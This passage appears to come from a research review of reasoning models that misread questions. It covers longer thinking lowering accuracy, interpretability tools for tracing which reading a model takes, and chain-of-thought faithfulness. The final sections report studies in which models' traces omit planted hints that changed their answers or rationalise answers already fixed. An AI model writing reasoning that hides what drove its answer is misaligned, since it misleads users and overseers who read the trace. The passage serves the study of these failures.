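But each row compares two models with different weights. Sonnet 4 is newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 is newer than GPT-4o, so the new models could do better even if thinking made them miss some puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash isn't a non-thinking model, since Jang and colleagues ran it both with and without thinking. The last column is also consistent with the losses Jang and colleagues found. Sonnet 4 missed 25 of the 69 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved, or 36%, although any model would miss some variants that another model solved.

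The puzzles also differ. The changes in ReasoningTrap make the answer obvious, so a long trace can add little and gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Some *PHANTOM RECALL* variants instead change a number, so the model has to work out the answer again.

The paper also tested a stricter prompt on five small open models. It told them to read the problem twice, list what it states, solve it step by step and check the answer against the question. It also banned memorized solutions and "standard" interpretations that the problem didn't state. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, and the best of the five, a Qwen model, went from 49.7% to 56.4%. All five already reasoned step by step under the ordinary prompt, so the gain came from what the stricter prompt told them to attend to, much as with the best hint in ReasoningTrap. The models still scored far lower than on the original problems.

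Some variants have debatable answers, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without getting any fur wet. The classic riddle's answer is that the river was frozen, but the expected answer here is that the dog is bald. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer answers, including this one, where the reader must now say which explanation is more likely.

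### Longer reasoning on trivial questions

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They varied the length in two ways. First, they asked for more or less thinking, using phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" along with a token budget, or the effort setting for OpenAI's models. Second, they let each model choose its own length, collected five responses to every question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

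Because the ranked responses all answer the same question, harder questions can't explain the trend, as they could in many earlier comparisons of length and accuracy. But a model may still write more because it is already confused. Asking for more thinking mostly avoids that problem, although it changed the actual length only moderately.

In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code, and then must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but with long thinking its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the math distractors and about 80% with the code. When DeepSeek-R1 chose how long to think, its accuracy with five math distractors fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. In the traces, models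 considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted these distractors, and it improved on the questions with code snippets as its reasoning effort increased. It had trouble with questions that imitate famous paradoxes. One gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but a model may start working through the Birthday Paradox, a well-known calculation of that probability. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, probably because they hid the resemblance to the paradox.

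Claude's errors on the fruit questions come from irrelevant details, while o3's errors here come from recognizing a familiar question, so only o3's count as substitution in this section. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also made o3's mistake, and their traces often began by naming the paradox. OpenAI hides its models' traces, so Gema and colleagues inferred the cause of o3's errors from the pattern of scores. When o3 set its own thinking length, its accuracy on these questions also stayed fairly stable, so the results don't show that longer thinking makes it rely more on the familiar framing.

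In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predict grades poorly. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their real grades to the prompt largely corrected this. With the examples, asking for more thinking still made o3-mini worse but made no real difference to the other eight models. The model understood the question with or without the examples, so this is an error of judgment that better information can fix.

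On logic puzzles with many clues, accuracy also fell as reasoning got longer when models chose how long to think, but not consistently when the researchers asked for a given amount. The longest responses may have come from models that were already stuck, which would explain the difference. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, so the results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

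### When the trace starts on another question

A model whose trace has begun to answer a different question could still detect the error and return to the question asked. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) by writing the start of the trace themselves. In one example, the question asks for p(8) of a fifth-degree polynomial, while the inserted text works on p(6) for a similar third-degree polynomial. Other insertions dealt with an unrelated question, solved the right question incorrectly, or rambled without content.

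Yang and colleagues first showed models a question with one of these texts and asked whether the text was helpful. DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, identified most of the rambling, unrelated and misdirected texts as unhelpful, but were poor at spotting incorrect solutions. The models tended to solve the question itself even when told not to, which is another case of a familiar task replacing the one asked. The researchers therefore had to write the opening words of the trace for this test.

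When the models' own traces began with the same texts, accuracy fell for every kind of insertion, by as much as 92% of its original level. Larger models were better at identifying an unrelated text but worse at recovering from a short one. When only the first tenth of an unrelated trace was inserted, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70B model on these short insertions. In 16 of the successes, the model detected in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question in the visible answer, and in five it succeeded by luck. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the unrelated material. The model reconsidered its work at least once in 29 of the 30 failed traces, but it was checking its steps within the wrong problem. Such checks can't repair a misreading unless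 the model compares its work with the original question.

Telling the models to look for mistakes hardly changed their accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the insertion raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect solutions and complete misdirected traces, but it still reached at most about half its normal level. Models rarely begin a trace on a completely unrelated question on their own, so the results are little guide to everyday use. The misdirected insertions are more realistic, but a complete one ends with a final answer, so a model can go wrong just by accepting it.

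### Instructions that get lost

A model can also stay on the topic of a request but fail to meet its conditions. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 541 prompts with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and on 1,150 more complicated prompts. On the simpler set, all but one of the models met fewer conditions with chain-of-thought prompting, and Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

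A built-in thinking mode has a much smaller effect. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90.6% to 90.2% on the simpler prompts and from 69.8% to 69.0% on the others. Senthil Kumar also found a small average effect in Qwen3. The claim in the paper's title therefore applies mainly to a prompting technique used on models that weren't built to think before answering.

Li and colleagues read the responses to see what reasoning changed. It helped with valid formatting and odd requirements, such as using the letter *q* six times. It hurt when the model planned the content and forgot a word limit, or added a helpful extra that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. In most of these failures, the model had understood the instruction but didn't carry it out.

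The researchers also found that models gave less attention to the words stating the conditions when they reasoned before answering. Part of this drop may be automatic, because a model's attention adds up to a fixed total and reasoning adds more text to spread it over. They trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason, which recovered much of the loss on the simpler prompts, but 10 of the 13 models in their table still did better by always answering directly.

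### Newer models

The studies above tested models from 2025 or earlier. Models tested in 2026 still give familiar answers to unfamiliar questions, but it is less clear that thinking makes this worse. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine recent models real riddles and plain questions that were worded like riddles but had no trick. The models answered 84.9% of the riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the plain questions, and they looked for a trick in about half of the plain questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually adapted to the plain questions, while each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them. Because the study compares kinds of question, it can't separate the effect of thinking from the effect of training on riddles.

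*ReverseMath* (2026) shows that a model can reach the right answer while thinking and then replace it with the answer to a familiar problem. The paper reverses existing math problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one case, a model correctly derived −1 but then argued for 20, the answer to the original problem. Models switched to the original answer more often on problems from older test sets, which is consistent with their having seen those answers in training.

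Some evidence favors reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the altered version, staying is better, but several models still recommended switching. Across the paper's classic problems and disguised versions of them, the worst-performing models, including GLM 5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4, had no active chain of thought. But these are different models from the ones that did well, so the gap may have other causes.

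## What do internal representations show about the reading a model has taken?

The model in *ReverseMath* that derived −1 and then argued for 20 must have understood the question at some point, but we know this only because its trace contains the right answer, −1. A wrong answer usually doesn't show whether the model ever took the intended reading, and, as Kou and colleagues point out, neither does cutting a trace short and forcing an answer. Some researchers therefore look for the reading in a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text.

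### Layers and tools

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Each token starts as a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" starts with the same list whether the sentence is about money or rivers. Each layer adjusts this list, or representation, partly by drawing on other tokens through attention, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's list. Researchers often use "neuron" to mean a single number that a layer computes. In nearly all the models in this section, a token's representation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

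A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from these numbers. To build one for "bank", a researcher collects the word's representations, *h*, from sentences where its sense is known, and fits the weights *w* and *b* in

p(money sense) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If a probe trained on the internal representation *h* correctly classifies a word's sense in new sentences, *h* contains information about that sense. The logit lens needs no training. It takes a representation from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's representation into next-token predictions. If "loan" and "account" are the top predictions at the word "bank", the representation probably contains the money sense.

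Probes and the logit lens show only that information is present. For example, a probe might be able to predict a question's length from *h* even if the length has no effect on the model's answer.

To find out whether a representation affects the output, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they replace it with the representation from another input and let the model continue. In steering, they add a chosen direction to it, such as the average difference between the representations of "bank" in money sentences and in river sentences. If the output changes, the representation affects it. But a patch replaces everything in the representation, including grammar and topic, so the change doesn't prove that the word's sense made the difference.

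### One pair of sentences, step by step

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) gives "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of a pair for patching. The words line up, as patching requires. But a patch at "bank" would change nothing, because the model processes "bank" before it reaches "money" or "fishing", so the word's representation is identical in both sentences.

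Putting the cue first solves this problem. With "For money, I went to the bank" and "For fishing, I went to the bank", the experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the money sentence and save its representation of "bank" at every layer.
2. Run it on the fishing sentence and note the ten words it considers most likely to come next.
3. Run the fishing sentence again, but at one layer, say layer 20, replace the representation of "bank" with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
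4. Count how many of the ten most likely next words now match those for the money sentence.
5. Repeat this for every layer, then in the opposite direction.

A swap at an early layer should have little effect, because the representation of "bank" contains little more than the word itself at that point, and later layers can still use "fishing" from earlier in the sentence. If a swap at layer 20 makes most of the predictions match the money sentence, then by that layer the representation of "bank" already contains most of the information the model uses to interpret the word.

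Swapping a representation in the last layers is almost certain to work, because the model predicts the next word directly from it. Swaps in the middle layers are therefore the most informative.

### Where the senses separate

Scott and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on words with unrelated senses, such as "bank", and words with related ones, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. They measured how far apart a word's two representations were with the cosine distance:

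distance = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The table shows results for words with unrelated senses in early, middle and late layers. The last column gives the share of the ten most likely next words that matched the other sentence after a swap, across both swap directions.

| Model | Distance between senses | Matching next words after a swap |
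|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 34% → 77–79% → 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 → 0.55 → 0.48 | 28–34% → 73–78% → 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 → 0.63 → 0.42 | 23–24% → 66–69% → 95% |

In all three models, the senses were farthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. But the next-word predictions decoded from each layer with the logit lens kept diverging through the last layer. Words with related senses showed the same pattern.

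Scott and colleagues conclude that late layers determine the output even though the two representations look more alike there. That is true, but a late swap could hardly have shown anything else, so the middle-layer swaps are better evidence. The researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40%. In these pairs, early swaps had almost no effect, while middle-layer swaps made about two-thirds to four-fifths of the predictions match those for the other sentence.

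The distances are harder to interpret because some cues come after the ambiguous word. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money." In the first sentence, only "The" comes before "bank", so "river" can't have influenced the word's representation. Scott and colleagues argue that the representation of each ambiguous word already reflects the relevant context. That isn't true of this pair, but it is true of others where the cues come first, such as "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and the sentence about a "wireless mouse".

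A control tested whether word order alone could explain the distances, using pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the distance between the two uses of a word was only 0.22 in these pairs, against 0.55 for the ambiguous words. However, the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences with ambiguous words mostly don't, so some of the difference may come from the surrounding words. A better comparison would use a word in the same sense in two different sentences.

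### Why similarity can mislead

Two representations can be almost identical by cosine distance and still lead to opposite predictions. Suppose "bank" has the representation (10, 1) after a sentence about money and (10, −1) after one about fishing. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Suppose also that the last step computes the score for "loan" minus the score for "river" by multiplying the second number by 5 and ignoring the first. The difference is +5 after the money sentence, which makes "loan" about 148 (e⁵) times as likely as "river", and −5 after the fishing sentence, which reverses those odds.

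Real representations have thousands of numbers, but a few large shared ones can dominate the similarity in the same way. Scott and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier result by Capone and colleagues, who asked models to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The ratings moderately matched human judgments but had little relation to the similarity of the models' own representations. For the same reason, if late-layer representations of a question were 98% similar with thinking off and on, that wouldn't show that the model had read the question the same way both times.

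A shared spelling can also make representations more alike than a shared meaning does. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared how nine models' neurons responded to four kinds of word pair. Responses were most similar for two uses of a word in the same sense, followed by the same word in different senses, different words with the same meaning, and unrelated words. The same-sense pairs, a comparison missing from Scott and colleagues' study, show that sense also affects similarity.

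Ait Hou and Hwa summarize the balance between spelling and meaning in one ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word and sense − unrelated words)

Each term is an average similarity. They report that the effects of word form and meaning simply add up, to a good approximation. If sharing a word adds *f* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *m*, the ratio becomes

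R = (f − m) / (f + m)

so word form's share of the total effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. Word form's share therefore falls from about 87% to about 65%, which means that spelling still matters more than meaning near the end.

Ait Hou and Hwa's figures suggest that the models may inherit much of this effect from the tokens' initial embeddings, where R is already 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the model. They say the effect is not just inherited, but a simpler account is that the embeddings already identify the word and the layers gradually add its meaning.

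The problem also affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable parts of a representation. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a combination of a few "features" chosen from tens of thousands, ideally with one concept per feature. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18 to 36% of the features active on words with several senses responded about equally to two different senses. Quadrupling the number of features made almost no difference in GPT-2.

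A feature that fires on "bank" is therefore evidence that the model has taken the money sense only if it doesn't fire when "bank" means a riverside. But not all of the 18 to 36% are features for particular word forms, though Ait Hou and Hwa tend to describe them that way. One of their examples responds to 232 different words and fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any one word. A feature could also ignore the difference between senses because it tracks something else, such as grammar.

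Information about word senses was concentrated in less than 1% of the neurons. A probe using only these neurons identified the sense 91.1% of the time, while one using neurons that didn't distinguish senses was right 41.9% of the time. The researchers had chosen the first group for responding differently to the two senses, so some advantage was guaranteed. Disabling neurons in GPT-2 gave better evidence. When those that favored one sense were disabled, the model got worse at predicting text that used that sense, while its predictions for text using the other sense were affected much less.

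### Neurons that signal an ambiguous question

Even a perfect probe for word senses wouldn't show whether the model represents a question as having several readings. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of ambiguity in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used two collections of ambiguous questions, along with clearer versions of the same questions. For example, adding "in Russia" makes "Who was the president in 1989?" clearer.

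In one study, a probe was trained to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones using a middle layer's representations, averaged over all the tokens. It was right on 90.7 to 97.1% of new questions, depending on the model and dataset. The signal appeared within the first five layers, before the model had written anything.

The researchers then added random noise to the neurons that the probe relied on most. Adding noise to one neuron in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, or three in Llama 3.1 8B, sharply reduced the probe's accuracy. The probes relied most on the same neurons in both datasets, and probes that used only these neurons did nearly as well as the full probes.

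To test whether the neurons affect behavior, Zhang and colleagues steered them while the models answered 500 ambiguous questions. The models had previously answered all of these questions directly, so the abstention rate without steering was 0%. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered models abstained or asked for clarification. The ranges below cover the two datasets.

| Model | Neurons identified | Abstained after steering only these | Abstained after steering all neurons |
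|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0–23.8% | 68.8–73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 50.4–52.0% | 62.8–93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 11.6–13.2% | 53.6–56.8% |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 16.6 to 56.2% of the ambiguous questions on which they had abstained. This is a large effect for one to three neurons, but there are two reasons to doubt that these neurons represent ambiguity.

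One possible confound is question length. The clear questions are ambiguous questions with detail added, so they are usually longer, and the main experiments don't compare questions of equal length. Averaging a neuron's values over all the tokens in a question could make the result depend on length. Language models often have a few neurons with enormous values at the first token of a text. If a neuron's value is 300 at the first token and close to 0 at the others, its average is about 30 over a 10-token question and about 20 over a 15-token one. A probe could then use length to separate the two groups without detecting ambiguity.

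Zhang and colleagues ran the probes on 1,000 mostly clear questions from another collection, TriviaQA, and the probes labeled 88.7 to 98.5% of them as clear. But TriviaQA questions also tend to be long, so length could still explain the result.

The other reason is that the researchers chose the steering direction by contrasting ambiguous questions on which the model abstained with clear questions it answered, so the direction may represent declining to answer as much as ambiguity. Applying the same steering to clear questions would help separate the two. If a model then declined to say who was president of Russia in a given year, the steering would have made it more reluctant to answer rather than better at noticing ambiguity. The researchers report checking whether the probes mislabel clear questions, but not how models respond to such questions under steering.

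If the signal represents ambiguity, it would support the finding in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models can often recognize an ambiguous question but rarely ask about it. Even then, the signal would show only that a question has several readings, not which one the model has taken.

### How a trace can change what a word means

All the representations so far come from text the model was given. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, tracked representations through the model's own reasoning. They used a planning puzzle called BlocksWorld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the same rules but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and one block "craves" another instead of being on top of it.

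To solve the puzzle, a model has to use "attack" in the sense the prompt gives it, despite what it has learned about the word. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of those with the "attack" wording. Across 15 sets of replacement words, its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It was lowest when the replacements suggested a different coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, so familiar meanings probably interfere with solving the puzzle.

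Successful traces usually ran to 15,000 or 20,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the model's representations of each action word at regular intervals, then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what was specific to that action. As the reasoning went on, the representation of "attack" became more like those of the words that replaced "pick up" in other versions of the puzzle. The similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens, when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans.

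To test whether this refinement helps, the researchers took representations from the later parts of successful traces and mixed them into the early parts of traces on 100 other puzzles:

new representation = ⅔ × original + ⅓ × refined

Kharlapenko and colleagues then rescaled the result to its original size. In the best case, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. The average gain across the different sets of words was at most about 3 points, which they call relatively low. The best result may be partly due to luck, since they tried many combinations of words and layers on 100 puzzles.

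Other details suggest the effect is real, though small. From about layer 20 onward, refined representations helped more than random numbers of the same size. Versions averaged over all the sets of words helped most, which suggests they captured the action rather than a particular word. In the early layers, even random numbers helped, perhaps because they disrupted the word's usual meaning. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones.

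This is the most direct evidence in this section that a model's representation of a word can change as it thinks. But the change doesn't seem to depend on reasoning training. When the researchers gave QwQ's traces to its base model, which hadn't had that training, the base model's representations adapted almost as quickly. Reading thousands of tokens that use "attack" in its new sense seems to be enough, and a model with a thinking mode can write those tokens itself. The prompt also defined every word, so the model was learning to apply a stated meaning. A user who asks about a "bank" gives no such definition, and if the trace settled on the wrong sense, further thinking might strengthen that sense in the same way.

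### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens often produces nonsense in the earlier layers, because it decodes every layer as if it represented information in the same way as the final layer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to list the words that a representation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later on.

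The method measures how a small change in a representation at layer ℓ would change the last layer's representation, at the same token or any later one. It averages this effect over many tokens and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here *t* is the token where the change happens and *t′* is the one where its effect appears. The lens then applies this average effect to a particular representation and converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

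lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts shows what a representation generally leads the model to say, rather than how it is used in one sentence.

One example begins "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this type, such a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

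The same method might reveal how a model has read a question before it answers. If an angler asks which bank is best for a beginner, the lens might show "river" or "money" at the end of the question. If swapping one word's pattern for the other's changed the advice, we would know that the answer depended on which sense of "bank" the model had represented. Gurnee and colleagues don't report this experiment, and their other results suggest where it could fail.

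In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and "Spanish" appeared in the lens. When researchers swapped it for "French", the model gave different answers if asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting how the model does a task.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a sentence that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked which part of speech came next. If choosing a word's sense works like choosing the right part of speech, a model could take the intended sense without any sign of it in the lens.

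The basic version of the lens also covers only single tokens. It can show "river", but there is no single token for "some but not all", so the lens isn't well suited to the implicature on which thinking has its clearest effect. Gurnee and colleagues describe an extension to longer phrases, and say the lens captures the relevant representations only approximately.

### An artificially ambiguous word

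The paper does include an experiment on ambiguity, though not of the ordinary kind. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the blank with a blend of two country names. They made the blend from the numbers with which the two tokens start:

blend = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the representation at every layer, for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the representation moved gradually from one country to the other as α increased. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. Even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible, the representation in the later layers tended to be closer to one country, and which one varied from sentence to sentence.

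This suggests that a model may settle on one interpretation while it is still reading, which would help explain why models so often choose a reading without saying so. But users don't type words that are halfway between two countries, and most of these sentences give no reason to prefer one country. "Bank" has two ordinary senses, and a model might well keep both available until it reaches a cue. Repeating the experiment with "bank" and cues of varying strength would be more relevant.

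Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on school math problems while removing the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, not counting those for words it was about to write. This lowered the model's score much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. They suggest that written steps hold information the model would otherwise have to keep internally. However, the score measures only whether the model solved the problems, so it doesn't show whether the model read them differently when it wrote out its reasoning.

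### Outside scrutiny of the lens

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary published with the paper, says the company invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment. Anthropic also released code and a demonstration on open models. Outsiders can use these to test the lens, but they can't repeat the main experiments because the weights of the Claude models aren't public.

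Part of the result also follows from the method, as the paper acknowledges. Gurnee and colleagues chose the patterns for their effect on what the model says, so it isn't surprising that changing them has that effect. The spider example is more convincing, since "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers also found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so it's unlikely that the "spider" pattern simply contained the number 8.

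### Comparing readings with thinking off and on

None of these studies compares a model's internal reading of the same question with thinking off and on. Kharlapenko and colleagues come closest to following a reading through a trace, but they don't compare it with a direct answer from the same model.

In Qwen3, the empty block that turns thinking off comes after the question. Because the model reads from left to right, its representations of the question's words are the same with thinking on or off. Thinking can change only what the model does with the question after first reading it. Comparing the two modes at the word "some" would show no difference, so the comparison has to use the representation just before the answer.

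A good test would use Qwen3-32B and scenarios like those Kou and colleagues wrote, where the speaker has checked either every case or only some of them. Researchers would train a probe on sentences that spell out the meaning, such as "some but not all passed" and "some, and perhaps all, passed". They would then apply the probe to sentences with plain "some" just before the model answers, both with thinking off and at the end of several different thinking traces. The table shows what four possible results would mean when the speaker has checked every case.

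| Reading with thinking off | Reading after thinking | Answer after thinking | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Literal | Literal | Thinking changed the interpretation |
| Pragmatic | Pragmatic | Literal | The model kept the interpretation but didn't act on it |
| Literal | Literal | Literal | The model was already literal without thinking |
| Literal | Pragmatic | Pragmatic | Thinking recovered the intended reading |

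Answers alone can't distinguish between the first two results. If the second were common, training a model to interpret speakers better wouldn't help much, because the problem would be in how it chooses its answer.

The probe would need to work equally well in both modes, and it might not, since one answer follows a short question and the other follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. It might also just pick up the trace's wording. If the trace says that "some" means at least one, a program could guess "literal" from the text alone. The researchers should therefore check how much the probe adds to a classifier that uses only the trace. The next section covers whether the trace reports what drove the answer.

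Finally, researchers would need to steer the representation toward the pragmatic reading just before the answer. If the probe has found the reading the model uses, the answer should change when the speaker has checked every case, and stay the same when the question is only whether the sentence is true. If both answers changed, the steering probably made the model favor "yes" or "no" rather than changing how it understood the speaker.

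## When does the written reasoning mislead about what drove the answer?

Most users can't probe a model's internal representations, so they read its reasoning trace to find out how it interpreted their question. This works only to the extent that the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful in several ways.

Written reasoning can mislead by leaving out something that drove the answer. Suppose an angler asks which bank is best for a beginner, and the prompt happens to include a colleague's note about savings accounts. The model recommends an account and writes in its trace that beginners need low fees. Without the note, it would have recommended a stretch of river, but the note does not appear in the trace.

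In other cases, the trace justifies an answer the model was already going to give. Suppose a model tends to answer "yes" to questions about opening hours, and a library that normally opens on Mondays will be closed this coming Monday for a public holiday. If someone asks "Is the library open on Monday?", the model reasons that the question is about Mondays in general and answers yes. If someone asks "Is the library closed on Monday?", it reasons that the question is about the coming Monday and answers yes again. Each trace presents the reading as the reason for the answer, but the tendency to answer "yes" determined the reading.

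A trace can also contain steps that have no effect on the answer. For example, a model might write that a teacher who says "some students passed" probably means not all did, and then give the same answer it would have given after writing the opposite.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps a model constructs to rationalize an answer it had already determined. It has a separate category for steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

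### Planting a hint

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say C. Then they ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should include it.

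disclosure rate = traces that acknowledge the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 30 of 100 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in the traces for 12 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 40%. The 70 unchanged answers don't count, because the hint may have played no part in them.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method of planting cues to Turpin and colleagues, who used it in 2023, before models had thinking modes. They used cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or an answer credited to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

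*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models with thinking traces, using six types of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) ran a similar test that also covered ordinary models. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the six types of hint from Chen et al.

| Study | Model | Disclosure rate |
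|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Reasoning models disclosed hints more often than ordinary models in Chua and Evans's test, but many of their traces still leave out something that changed the answer. The measured disclosure rate also depends heavily on the test and how it is graded. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints 39% of the time in one study and 59% in another, and Young found that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, agreement between graders was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences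 between models' rates are therefore weak evidence that one model discloses hints more often than another.

Young's 41,832 runs work out to one run per model for each question without a hint and one with each of the six hints, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. In those cases, the lack of any mention of the hint in the trace isn't an omission.

A keyword search found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace. A keyword match also doesn't show that the model admitted being influenced, since a trace can mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, someone who reads only the final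 answer will miss more than someone who reads the trace.

All these hints point to an answer, not to a reading of the question. A closer test would be to plant a cue that favors one sense of an ambiguous word and then search the trace for it. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The context that settles a word's sense is usually helpful, so the trace might leave it out too. If the user mentions fishing and the model takes "bank" to mean a riverside without noting why, its trace is incomplete, but the reading is right.

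### Yes to both questions

In a hint experiment, the researchers choose the outside influence. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for post-hoc reasoning without planting an influence. They asked models to compare two things, such as the lengths of two books, and then asked the same question with the two swapped. If one book is longer, the correct answers are "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

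They collected 4,834 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times, reasoning step by step. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The model also had to lean toward "yes" or "no" on that whole group of questions, and its errors had to go in the same direction. These conditions exclude most cases where the model doesn't know the answer and guesses.

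The table shows results for 12 of the 16 models and settings tested. The last column gives the share of unfaithful pairs in which the model switched its line of argument between the two versions.

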